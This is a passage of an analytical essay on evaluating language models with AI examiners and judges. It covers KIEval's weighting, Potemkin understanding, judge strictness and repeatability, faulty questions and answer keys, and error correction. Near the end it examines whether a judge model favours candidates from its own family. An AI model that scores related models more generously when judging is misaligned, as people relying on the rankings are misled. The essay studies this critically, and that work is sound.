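Anyone who wants a ranking must combine the scores, and the weights can determine who comes first. Suppose two candidates answer the brine question. Candidate A writes one neat sentence with the wrong answer and a weak reason. Candidate B does the calculation correctly but buries it in a long account of sea ice.

| | Accuracy | Logic | Relevance | Coherence | Conciseness | Equal weights | Accuracy and logic doubled |
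| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.20 | 2.86 |
| Candidate B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.29 |

With equal weights, the candidate that got the physics wrong scores higher than B. B overtakes it when accuracy and logic each count more than 1.25 times as much as the other dimensions, so the ranking of the same two replies depends on a judgement about which dimensions matter most.

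This can happen with real scores too. On C-Eval, Yi-6B scored 53.1 for accuracy and LLaMA-2 13B scored 48.4. Yi-6B was also ahead in *KIEval*'s overall mark, by 55.6 to 54.4. But a plain average of the five dimensions puts LLaMA-2 13B ahead, by 60.4 to 59.1, because it scored higher for relevance, coherence and conciseness.

The overall mark appears to favour accuracy and logic, which is sensible, but readers can't see the weights GPT-4 uses, and these may change if another model replaces it as evaluator. Overlap between dimensions also affects the weighting. If accuracy and logic both measure correctness, a plain average of the five dimensions gives correctness two fifths of the total, although nobody chose that weight.

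When the question is about leaks, it is probably best to leave relevance and conciseness out of the total and report them separately. Both matter to somebody choosing an assistant, but neither measures whether a candidate understands why ice floats.

### Potemkin understanding

Even if the examiner solved all these problems and its accuracy score reflected only correct answers to good follow-up questions, people could still dispute whether a few correct answers show understanding in a language model as they do in a person. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that they don't.

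Mancoridis and colleagues start by explaining why short exams work for people. One could ask countless questions about haikus, but people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. Somebody who believes the lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so asking for the definition is enough to expose the mistake. The researchers call a set of questions a keystone if nobody with a human misunderstanding of the concept could answer all of them correctly.

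In their notation, an interpretation f of a concept sorts every relevant text into valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest set S of texts such that any interpretation a person might have that agrees with f* on all of S is f* itself. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with f* on all of S but differs from f* elsewhere. The name comes from the Potemkin villages, which were supposedly built as façades. A test made for people is valid for models only if models misunderstand in the same ways as people.

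To look for such cases, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Their definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. For each concept it had defined correctly, a model then had to decide whether something was an example, produce an example under certain constraints, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

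The failure rates, called potemkin rates, were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for producing and 0.40 for editing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't.

The 0.55 for classification is double the models' error rate, which was about 28%. Classification is a yes-or-no question, so a guesser would be wrong half the time, and Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the rate to make guessing equal 1. The other two rates are plain error rates.

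A second experiment didn't need human labels. When a model had answered an MMLU question correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them, and marked its own answers. It also wrote some slightly wrong answers on purpose, so approving every answer wouldn't earn a good score. The score is based on how often the model rejected an answer written to be correct or approved one written to be wrong. The overall score was 0.62, again doubled, so this happened in about 31% of cases. Mancoridis and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, since a model can also make a mistake and then approve it.

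### How strong is the case against the models?

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong post, criticizes the doubling and reverses it by halving the numbers, so that Llama-3.3's lower bound of 0.82 becomes 0.41. Both versions are correct, but a reader who sees 0.82 may think the model contradicted itself four times out of five. A score of 0.41 makes the model sound much better, although random guessing would have done only slightly worse.

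A bigger gap in the evidence is the lack of a human comparison. The argument assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it. Mancoridis and colleagues support this with examples of mistakes that such people wouldn't make, rather than test results from people. The ABAB example is convincing, but the assumption is less clearly true for other tasks. Many students can define a Shakespearean sonnet but would fail to write one in correct metre. In the psychology questions, the models had to find biases in posts from a Reddit forum where people ask if they are overreacting, and experts supplied the correct labels. A person who knew the definitions well might well disagree with some of those labels.

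The automated measures also rank the models differently. In a separate test of coherence, the models produced an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and later judged whether it was one. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves most often, in roughly 30% of cases, while OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini did so in fewer than 2%. In the MMLU experiment, Claude had the lowest rate of all the models, well below o3-mini's. If both tests measured a general lack of understanding, they should rank the models in a similar order.

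All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026. The argument about keystones doesn't depend on the rates, though. One consequence for examiners is that explanations are weak evidence of understanding. Most of these models could explain nearly everything and still got a good share of the applications wrong, so an interactor that relies mostly on "why?" questions will overrate them.

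Follow-up questions are also a small sample, and the examiner, like a teacher, relies on a few answers to predict the rest. Mancoridis and colleagues checked whether a longer exam would help. Before crediting a model with a concept, they required correct classifications as well as a definition, and then they tested the model on ten more examples. The longer requirement brought only modest improvements. Five good rounds with an examiner may therefore predict the sixth less well for a model than for a student.

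### Understanding, or recall of more text?

The brine and pebble questions are old puzzles, and a large model was probably trained on many versions of both. A sceptic could therefore argue that the candidate that "understands" may just have memorised more text than the one that recalls, and that each follow-up question may only test recall of more of that text.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memorization, comprehension and reasoning. Memorization is the ability to reproduce a text almost word for word, and it fails when the wording changes more than slightly. Comprehension, defined rather narrowly, means learned associations that survive rewording and other small changes. Reasoning is a search through intermediate ideas in which each step, and the decision to stop, depends on what the search has found so far.

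A leak can turn a test of reasoning into a test of memorization or comprehension. Memorization is enough if the test itself was in the training data, and comprehension is perhaps enough if the data contained thousands of similar problems. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school mathematics problems in the style of GSM8K with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may need to reason to solve the next problem, while the second can solve it by something like muscle memory.

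In these terms, rewording a question catches only memorization. *StructEval* trained models on leaked tests and found that they kept most of their advantage on reworded questions, which fits this. Answering a new question on the same subject takes more than memorization, but how much more depends on the candidate's training data, which the examiner usually has no information about.

The ice example shows how far the sceptic's argument can go. A cube of m grams, floating in a liquid that weighs ρ grams per millilitre, pushes aside m/ρ millilitres and melts into m millilitres of water. The liquid therefore gains

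m − m/ρ

millilitres, which is 0 for fresh water (ρ = 1) and 5 for the 30-gram cube in brine (ρ = 1.2). With cubes of 1 to 100 grams and 20 different liquids, an examiner can ask 2,000 questions. Very few of those combinations can ever have appeared in print, so a candidate that gets them all right isn't looking up answers. It must have something that does the work of the formula.

The candidate may have stored the formula and only be filling in the numbers. Nwadike and colleagues might call that comprehension. The frameworks' working definition of understanding includes applying knowledge, so by that definition filling in the numbers shows some understanding, though not much. The pebble requires a change to the formula itself, and a candidate that makes the change correctly has gone a step further. There is no obvious point where recall ends and understanding begins. An examiner can instead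 report how far its questions can depart from the seed question before the candidate answers incorrectly, which is more informative than a yes or no.

Nwadike and colleagues think answers alone can never be enough to show understanding. They want evaluators to check whether the steps a model takes to reach its answer are valid and whether those steps actually produced the answer. *KIEval*'s logic score covers only the validity of what the candidate writes. A candidate can recite a valid explanation, and a marker who sees only that explanation can't tell that the candidate didn't work it out.

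The best defence of the examiners is that every examination has this problem, because a teacher can't observe a student's understanding directly either. If the student explains why the level stays the same, answers the brine question correctly and then works out the pebble question, the teacher concludes that the student understands buoyancy, without asking for further proof. Rejecting the same evidence from a model simply because it is a model would mean deciding that it doesn't understand before examining it.

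This seems right about the kind of evidence needed, but Mancoridis and colleagues have a good answer about the amount. A teacher can stop after three questions because long experience with students shows which misunderstandings are likely. People have much less experience with language models, and it goes out of date with each new generation. The examiner therefore has to ask more questions and, above all, more varied ones. Ten questions that have the candidate sort examples, construct new ones and repair faulty ones would probably reveal more than ten requests for an explanation.

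## How consistent are the marks with people, with other examiners and over repeated runs?

An answer key can settle each mark in a prepared test, but an examiner that holds a conversation has to judge free text. GPT-4 gave every mark in the original *KIEval* experiments, so the scores are only as dependable as its judgement of the replies.

### GPT-4 against three human raters

Yu and colleagues compared GPT-4's marks with people's on 100 conversations from all five benchmarks and all seven candidates. They cut each conversation to one round, and three people rated the candidate's reply from 1 to 4. All three had co-written the paper but had not seen the models' replies before.

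The raters agreed with each other fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.624. Kappa measures how much more often two raters give the same mark than they would by chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect agreement). If two raters would agree on 30% of replies by chance, a kappa of 0.624 would mean they agreed on about 74%.

The average of the three ratings had a correlation of 0.814 with GPT-4's overall mark under *KIEval*'s instructions, and 0.520 with its mark under MT-Bench's instructions. Since the same model marked both times, the improvement must come from *KIEval*'s instructions. But the human raters also used *KIEval*'s scoring guide, which probably gave it an advantage. Raters with a different guide might have agreed more with the MT-Bench marks.

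GPT-4's marks on the separate dimensions correlated with the human raters' scores at 0.768 for logic, 0.761 for accuracy, 0.750 for coherence, 0.633 for relevance and 0.611 for conciseness. The raters gave each reply a single score, so 0.768 is the correlation between GPT-4's logic mark and a person's general opinion of the reply. Nobody checked whether people would give the same marks for logic.

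The comparison supports GPT-4's marking of single replies, but it doesn't show whether the examination separates recall from understanding, because the raters judged the quality of each reply and not whether it was recalled. In the ice example, the recalling candidate's first reply was a correct textbook explanation, and a person would presumably have given it full marks, as the evaluator did. The question about brine revealed that the candidate was relying on recall, and a check on isolated rounds can't test how well the interactor chooses such questions.

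### What do the weights and early stopping add?

Yu and colleagues also removed parts of the scoring method to see how much each contributes to agreement with people:

| Version of the score | Correlation with human scores | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early rounds weighted more, early stopping | 0.768 | 0.759 |
| Early rounds weighted more, no early stopping | 0.737 | 0.751 |
| Equal weights, early stopping | 0.730 | 0.721 |
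| Equal weights, no early stopping | 0.691 | 0.715 |

Each device seems to help a little. Early stopping adds less than 0.01 to the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores. It may mostly lower scores that were already low.

The full version reaches 0.768 here but 0.814 in the main comparison, although both use the same set of conversations. Yu and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that the second test scored whole conversations, as it would need to for the weights to have any effect. But the human ratings covered only one round. If that was usually the first, a formula that favours early rounds would agree better with people for that reason alone, and the test would provide little evidence about whether the weights are a good idea.

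### The same conversations, marked by Claude 3

Because *KIEval* separates the interactor from the evaluator, Yu and colleagues could keep GPT-4 as interactor and have Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus do the marking. They tried this with three candidates on ARC-Challenge:

| Candidate | Overall, GPT-4 | Overall, Claude 3 | Conciseness, GPT-4 | Conciseness, Claude 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 95.5 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
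| LLaMA-2 70B | 84.1 | 96.4 | 75.6 | 84.6 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 74.4 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 85.2 |

The published rank correlation between the two evaluators is 0.898, calculated from 18 pairs of scores that cover five dimensions and an overall score for each of three candidates. It therefore partly reflects agreement that models do better on relevance than on conciseness, rather than agreement about which candidate is better. Both evaluators put the three candidates in the same order on the overall score, but two random orderings of three would match one time in six. They disagree about which LLaMA model is better on conciseness.

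Ranks can agree while scores differ because a ranking ignores how high the scores are. Suppose one evaluator gives a candidate the score x, and another always gives

y = a + bx, with b greater than 0

If one examiner gives a score of a + bx whenever another gives x, and b is positive, the two will rank candidates the same way and their scores will have a correlation of exactly 1. With a = 70 and b = 0.25, for example, scores of 40, 60 and 80 become 80, 85 and 90.

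A pass mark depends on how high each evaluator's marks are, which the correlation doesn't measure. In this example, a pass mark of 70 with the first evaluator corresponds to 87.5 with the second. In the real results, LLaMA-2 7B would fail with GPT-4 and pass with Claude 3 at any pass mark from 75 to 91. A rule such as "a model must score at least 80" therefore means little unless it names the evaluator.

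The scores Claude 3 gives are also bunched near the top. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 70B differed by 11.4 points with GPT-4 as evaluator but by only 2.3 with Claude 3. A random change of a few points could reverse their order under Claude 3 but is unlikely to under GPT-4. Scores are most likely to be this close among strong candidates, so rankings of leading models are probably less reliable than a correlation from 2024 suggests.

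### Strict and lenient markers

Newer judges show the same pattern. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, used three judge models. The rankings from each pair of judges had a correlation of at least 0.98, and all three judges put GPT-5.5 first. But Claude Opus 4.6's score varied by 8.7 percentage points depending on the judge. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 models marked each other, and the average correlation between two markers was lower, at 0.609. Correcting for how generous each marker was moved no model more than two places in the ranking.

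Sunkavalli directly measured how strictly 12 models marked essays. On 977 Portuguese essays with marks from 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below. Their correlations with the human marks were almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.53, so correlation alone would not have revealed the 219-point gap between their average marks.

People are much closer to each other in strictness than models are, at least after training. On four sets of English essays, two trained markers differed by at most 1% of the scale on average, while the eleven models covered 15% to 33% of it. Sunkavalli found that the models' spread was still 8 to 15 times as large as the people's after allowing for the wider spread expected from eleven markers than from two.

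An examiner's strictness can greatly change which essays pass. With a pass mark of 600 points, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56% of the collection's essays despite their having passed under the human marks. Adjusting its marks using 100 human-scored essays reduced this to 10%, but it then passed another 16% that the human marks had failed. About a quarter of the results still differed from the human ones, so correcting for average strictness does not remove the disagreement about individual essays.

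Frameworks that turn marks into verdicts have the same problem. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) decides pass or fail by a threshold on five dimensions, and one of its five judges, Gemma 4 31B, gave higher average marks than the others on every dimension. Adjusting a judge to match human marks assumes that people agree on those marks. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) recommends this adjustment only for measures on which the human raters are consistent.

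A new version of the same model can also mark differently. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average mark on identical essays by 133 points, and all five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted the marks by more than chance would explain. A laboratory that examined one candidate before such an update and another after it could mistake the change of examiner for a difference between the candidates. A fairly cheap check is to have both versions mark the same 20 saved replies. On essays, 20 replies were usually enough to detect four of the five changes, but the smallest change, of 19 points, needed about 100.

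### When human examiners disagree

So far, human marks have served as the standard, but people can disagree a good deal among themselves. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar examination. Each received the question, the official marking rules, a reference answer and the candidate's answer.

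They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for several markers at once and can count large differences more heavily than small ones. Alpha was 0.36 among the three human examiners and 0.77 among three leading models of early 2026 (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro). These figures are rough because they come from only 15 answers, and the 95% interval for the human examiners runs from −0.09 to 0.71.

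Nearly all the gap comes from one of the three questions. On the other two, people and models both had an alpha of 0.75. On the third, three of the answers reached the right conclusion without naming the section of the law that decided the case. The rules allow at most 1 point out of 10 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning, but they don't cover this omission, so either reading is defensible. One examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2, and the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

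The models didn't split the way the people did. Twenty-two of the 26 were in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently marked like the strict one. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude 4.7 Opus, averaged 7.3 and 6.8 on the disputed answers. The models' high agreement partly reflects a shared preference for one of two legitimate readings, so it does not make them better markers than the people. Yu and colleagues suggest a vote among several evaluators, but that would hide the other reading altogether.

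*KIEval*'s marking guide has similar gaps. Suppose a candidate correctly answers that the brine overflows and gives both volumes, but never states that a floating body displaces its own weight of liquid. One marker could treat this as a minor shortcoming and give 3 for logic, while another could see a missing premise and give 2. The guide doesn't specify which mark is right, so if evaluators all give 3, their agreement may only reflect a shared preference.

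A second result matters even more for conversations. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues withheld the model answer, the three models' alpha fell from 0.77 to 0.47. *KIEval*'s evaluator has no model answer for most of the questions it marks, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how well two evaluators would agree there. (What happens when they are confidently wrong is a separate matter.)

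### Marking the same reply twice

An evaluator can also give the same answer different marks on repeated runs. The three models in the Thai study marked the 15 answers three more times at a temperature of zero. Claude 4.6 Opus was almost perfectly consistent across the runs, with an alpha of 0.998. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro 0.877.

Results elsewhere vary widely, mainly with what the model has to decide. Marking is most repeatable with concrete yes-or-no criteria. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model marked 435 geometry papers four times against 28 such criteria, and the totals from different runs correlated at about 0.99. Overall ratings are much less stable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 models rate single replies ten times each, and even the best gave something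 other than their most common rating about a quarter of the time. *KIEval*'s marks from 1 to 4, with labels such as "below average", are closer to overall ratings.

Judges are least consistent when the options are close in quality. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini choose the better of two replies 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the choices differed from the model's own majority choice. On one question more than half did, because ties also counted as a choice. The pairs were deliberately close, with average ratings of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so these figures come from a stress test and are not typical error rates. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored eight successive versions of each of 39 tables three times. All three scores matched for 68.6% of the versions,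 but the judge picked the same best version or versions every time for only 41% of the tables.

Averages over many answers are far steadier than single marks. In *ListQA* (2026), one judge scored 9,045 answers from each of three Claude models five times. Between 10% and 14% of the answers did not get the same score every time, but no model's average moved by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1.

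A rough calculation suggests that the same would hold for *KIEval*. Suppose that marking the conversations again changes a quarter of the marks by one step, up or down with equal probability. One step is a third of the scale, or about 33 points out of 100, so the typical change per mark is 33 × √0.25, or roughly 17 points. A candidate with 200 conversations has about 900 marked replies, so if the changes are independent, its average score will typically move by 17/√900, or less than 0.6 points. Errors may carry over between rounds because the evaluator's input includes its earlier marks. Even if they affected whole conversations, the average would typically move by only about 1.2 points. The score for a single five-round conversation would typically move by at least 7 points, so it is a poor basis for claims about one topic.

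Small changes in marks can affect the ranking when candidates are close. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for the public sector, repeated its marking ten times and found that the uncertainty was about as large as the gaps between models next to each other in the ranking, so it recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers. In *MiroEval* (2026), the order of four systems stayed the same over three runs, although scores on individual dimensions fluctuated.

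Averaging more repeated marks makes the result more precise, but it doesn't correct for the examiner's strictness or bring the result closer to the human mark. Most of the models in Sunkavalli's study needed only one marking per essay to be reasonably self-consistent, and the rest needed two. But on three of four sets of English essays, even the best model agreed less closely with a trained marker than a second trained marker did.

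### Running the whole interview again

Marking saved conversations again leaves out the variation in the questions and replies. Kim and colleagues measured this too by repeating the entire interview five times for each setting, with GPT-4o as examiner and GPT-3.5 and two Llama models as candidates. The table gives the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between one run and the average, in percentage points:

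| Questions | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Attempt 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DepthQA | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| MATH, all problems | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| MATH, easier problems | 11.2 | 11.3 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| MATH, harder problems | 5.3 | 10.3 | 12.8 | 13.7 | 13.3 |

On DepthQA, results vary less between runs as the candidate receives more feedback, but on the harder mathematics problems they vary more. Kim and colleagues attribute the increase to candidates that get almost nothing right at first and then occasionally reach the answer after a hint. They conclude that the method is robust in most cases.

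Much of the pattern would appear even with a perfectly consistent examiner. If a candidate has a probability p of answering each of N questions correctly, chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/N)

The predicted spread is largest when p is one half and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. On DepthQA, the three candidates' scores rose from between 91% and 96% to about 98% over three attempts, which left little room to vary. On MATH, they rose from between 8% and 25% to between 30% and 55%, much closer to one half. From these scores, the formula predicts that the spread should halve on DepthQA and grow by a little over a third on MATH. The DepthQA prediction is only approximate, because the score there is a share of correct facts. In the experiment, the spread halved on DepthQA and grew by about 60% on MATH. The extra growth on MATH may come from hints that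 differ between runs, though five runs are too few to be sure.

High scores also complicate a second check by Kim and colleagues, on whether the examiner favours long answers. On DepthQA, the correlation between length and score was 0.371 with ordinary LLM-as-a-judge marking, and it weakened as the interview went on. They think the interview may reduce the bias. But once nearly every answer scores close to 100%, there is little variation in score left to correlate with length. The original correlation needn't be a bias either, because better models may write longer answers. A cleaner test would be to pad some answers without adding facts and check whether their marks rise.

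Some of the variation between interviews comes from the candidate, which ran at temperature 1 in these experiments and so gave different answers in each run. This variation seems to shrink as models improve. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) had two models diagnose the same computer failures three times. The share of cases that a model solved in some runs but not in others was 32% to 36% for Luna, the weaker model, and only 7% to 8% for Sol, the stronger one, depending on the method.

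Yu and colleagues reported no repeated runs of *KIEval* because they expected identical replies each time. The closest recent comparison is *EvoGenUI-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models build and revise user interfaces over several turns. One model, MiMo-V2.5, both interacts with the interfaces and marks them. In three complete runs with the same candidate, Qwen3.6-Plus, the pass rate ranged from 39.7% to 46.4%, although the three types of task ranked in the same order each time. If *KIEval* varies as much, a gap of five points between two candidates each examined once could easily be due to chance.

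## What happens when the examiner is wrong, biased or weaker than the candidate?

Repeating an interview averages out random errors, but if the examiner makes the same error every time, repetition makes the wrong result look more certain. Suppose the examiner mistakenly marks on the basis that melting ice leaves the level of brine unchanged because floating ice displaces its own weight. It will give full marks for accuracy to the candidate that recites the stored answer and the lowest mark to the one that did the calculation.

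This kind of mistake is quite likely, because the old puzzle is probably in the examiner's training data as well as the candidate's. The examiner can also make mistakes earlier, when it writes a question or gives a hint.

### Faulty questions and hints

Kim and colleagues checked the work of three examiners by hand. Four of them reviewed between 100 and 162 examples of each task, with candidates that ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o. The table shows how often the examiner's work was acceptable:

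| Examiner's task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewriting the seed question | 89.5% | 84% | 73% |
| Giving feedback | 85.8% | 73.5% | 58.1% |
| Asking a follow-up question | 93.8% | 85% | 62% |

Because the samples are small, the figures for GPT-4o are uncertain by four to six points either way. If faults in the three tasks were independent, an interview with one task of each type would have no faults about 72% of the time with GPT-4o, 52% with the larger Llama and 26% with the smaller one.

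GPT-4o sometimes criticized things the candidate had got right or repeated an earlier hint word for word. It also treated the reference solution as the only correct one, although the marking instructions for mathematics describe it as just a guide. A useless hint wastes one of the candidate's attempts, which lowers the scores after feedback. Faulty follow-ups dealt with minor details or with points the candidate had not yet raised.

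Faulty rewrites may explain part of GPT-4o's 11-point drop on the rewritten mathematics problems. If 10.5% of the rewrites were faulty and impossible to score on, GPT-4o would lose about 6 points, more than half of the drop. This is an upper estimate, because some faults only make a problem harder, and the audit also included rewrites of science questions.

Zhu and colleagues ran a much larger audit of their rewritten multiple-choice questions. Thirty people with at least a bachelor's degree checked 1,800 items, 600 for each of the three abilities. They judged 94% of the items equivalent to the originals and found the answer still correct in 97%.

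An error rate of 3% is about as large as some of the differences the test is meant to measure. GPT-4 Turbo lost about 3 points on the MMLU versions for problem solving and domain knowledge. If the errors in the answer key are spread evenly over the three versions, they alone would lower its score by about 2.5 points. They could therefore explain most of the loss that looks like distraction or missing knowledge.

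A prepared test at least gives every candidate the same faulty questions, but in a conversation one candidate may get three bad questions and another none, so the faults can also change the ranking.

### A faulty answer key in *AdEval*

Yang prints a complete set of six questions that *AdEval* produced, one for each of Bloom's levels, and at least three are faulty. All six are about regular expressions and come from the pattern `(a* + b)*(c + d)`, where the plus sign means "or".

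One is the "creating" question, whose key gives option C, `(a* + b+)(c|d)`, although option A, `(a*b+)(c|d)`, fits the description. The question requires at least one b, but if the middle plus sign is read as "or", option C accepts "c" and rejects "abc". Option A correctly rejects "c" and accepts "abc".

Option C fits the description only if the middle plus sign means concatenation, which joins two patterns in sequence, as it does in another question in the set. But option C is then equivalent to option A, so the question has two right answers. A candidate that chooses A is right on either reading but is still marked wrong.

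The "applying" question asks which option describes the same pattern as the original. The answer key gives D, `(a+b)*(c|d)`. According to *AdEval*'s own background text, the plus sign and the vertical bar both mean a choice, so options A, `(a|b)*(c|d)`, and B, `(a+b)*(c+d)`, are equally correct. A candidate that understands this can only guess among the three, so it has a one in three chance of the mark, compared with one in four for a candidate that knows nothing about regular expressions.

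The "evaluating" question, which calls the plus sign a concatenation operator, asks why the vertical bar is a better choice in the original pattern. That pattern has no vertical bar and uses the plus sign instead.

These mistakes could spread to new questions, because the same six questions are the only worked example in *AdEval*'s instructions for writing questions at Bloom's levels. The instructions for ordinary questions have two examples, and one of them is also faulty. In it, a processor must compute AB + ABC + BC, but the steps in the answer marked correct compute AB + ABC + C. With A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, the correct result is 14, but those steps give 11. None of the other three options computes the expression either.

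*AdEval* does check for such faults, using a vote among three language models. The models rejected 5.8% of its questions on MMLU, compared with 9.0% for Auto-Dataset and 7.5% for LatestEval. Yang reports these rejection rates as error rates, but the models may miss faulty questions and reject good ones.

The single example in their instructions is also wrong. It gives a question about the US Supreme Court with its correct answer, but the response shown is 0, the code for an incorrect answer. For regular expressions, a program that tested each option on a few short strings would be a better check than a vote.

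### How errors carry over between rounds

If an examiner gave correct feedback 90% of the time and its errors were independent, 90 out of 100 interviews would be free of faulty feedback after one round, 81 after two and 73 after three. Kim and colleagues measured a smaller drop of 1.6 points by the second round and 4 points by the third, which would leave roughly 88 and 86 interviews free of faulty feedback.

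This is good for the average interview, but it means that errors cluster. Suppose the feedback is right in 90 of 100 interviews in each of the first two rounds. About 88.4 interviews would be right in both rounds, so only 1.6 of the 10 that began with an error would be right in the second. About 84% of the interviews that start with an error would therefore have another in the next round.

The five rounds are therefore not independent checks. If the examiner is wrong about how brine behaves, its further questions about brine will mostly repeat the error. Starting new conversations from other seed questions protects against this much better than lengthening each conversation. *KIEval*'s weights make the problem slightly worse because they count the early rounds most, and an error that starts there can persist through later rounds.

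### Correcting for wrong verdicts

An evaluator can also misjudge replies to perfectly good questions. If its error rates are known, simple algebra can correct the average score. Assume that the evaluator only marks replies as right or wrong. Its sensitivity is the share of right replies that it marks as right, and its specificity is the share of wrong replies that it marks as wrong. The score it reports is then

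observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The first part counts the right replies it accepts, and the second the wrong replies it accepts by mistake. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

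Suppose an examiner with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 marks 62% of a candidate's replies as right. The share that is actually right is then (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.7 = 0.60. Out of 100 replies, 60 are right, and the examiner accepts 54 of those plus 8 of the 40 wrong ones, which makes 62.

The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel, but it grows when they don't. With the same evaluator, a candidate that gets only 20% right would score 34%, and one that gets 95% right would score 86.5%. Without correction, weak candidates score too high and strong ones too low, which narrows the gaps between their scores.

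Correcting the score requires measuring the evaluator's error rates first, usually by having people mark a sample of the replies. If they check 100 replies, 60 right and 40 wrong, errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity will typically shift the corrected score by about 5 points. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the evaluator accepts right and wrong replies equally often, and no correction can recover the true score. *KIEval*'s marks from 1 to 4 would need either a cut-off between right and wrong or a larger table of error rates, which would require checking even more replies.

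A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the same error rates for every candidate. Suppose two candidates both get 60% right, but one writes its wrong answers so fluently that the examiner accepts 40% of them instead of 20%. Its observed rate rises to 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70. Corrected with the usual specificity of 0.8, this becomes 0.50 / 0.7, or about 0.71, so the more fluent candidate appears to lead by 11 points even though both are equally accurate.

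It can even rank the worse candidate first. If the fluent candidate gets only 50% right, the evaluator reports 65% and the formula gives about 64%, still above the other candidate's 60%.

A candidate that has memorized a benchmark is likely to give fluent wrong answers. In the brine question, it repeats a well-phrased textbook sentence, while a candidate that never saw the question may make a clumsy error that any marker would notice. The formula is therefore least reliable for comparing candidates that memorized the benchmark with those that didn't, which is the comparison the examiner frameworks are meant to make. Estimating the examiner's error rates separately for each candidate, from that candidate's own replies, would fix this but multiply the human work by the number of candidates.

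Correcting the average also does not change the individual verdicts. In the example, 8 of the 62 replies the evaluator accepts are wrong, and the formula cannot identify which ones.

### Does an examiner favour its own relatives?

Kim and colleagues list self-enhancement bias, a model's preference for its own output, among the known weaknesses of LLM-as-a-judge. This bias matters in these frameworks because the examiner often comes from the same company as one of the candidates. GPT-4 examined GPT-3.5 in *KIEval*, and GPT-4o examined itself in *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*.

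The conversations that Yu and colleagues had both GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus mark offer a rough test. These are the scores for accuracy:

| Candidate | Marked by GPT-4 | Marked by Claude 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.6 | 98.6 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 81.9 | 98.3 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 70.6 | 90.9 |

With GPT-4 as evaluator, GPT-3.5 scored 12.7 points higher than LLaMA-2 70B. With Claude 3 as evaluator, the gap was only 0.3 points. A difference in strictness doesn't obviously explain this, because the two evaluators agreed much better on the gap between the two LLaMA models (11.3 and 7.4 points), where neither was scoring a model from its own family.

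This looks like favouritism, but a reasonable alternative is that Claude 3 gave both GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 70B nearly full marks, which left no room on its scale to show a difference between them. Yu and colleagues also report results from AlpacaEval, a benchmark they judged with GPT-4, where LLaMA-2 70B had a win rate of 92.7% and GPT-3.5 only 81.7%. If GPT-4 generally favoured related models, it should have favoured GPT-3.5 there too, unless the LLaMA model's longer answers outweighed that preference.

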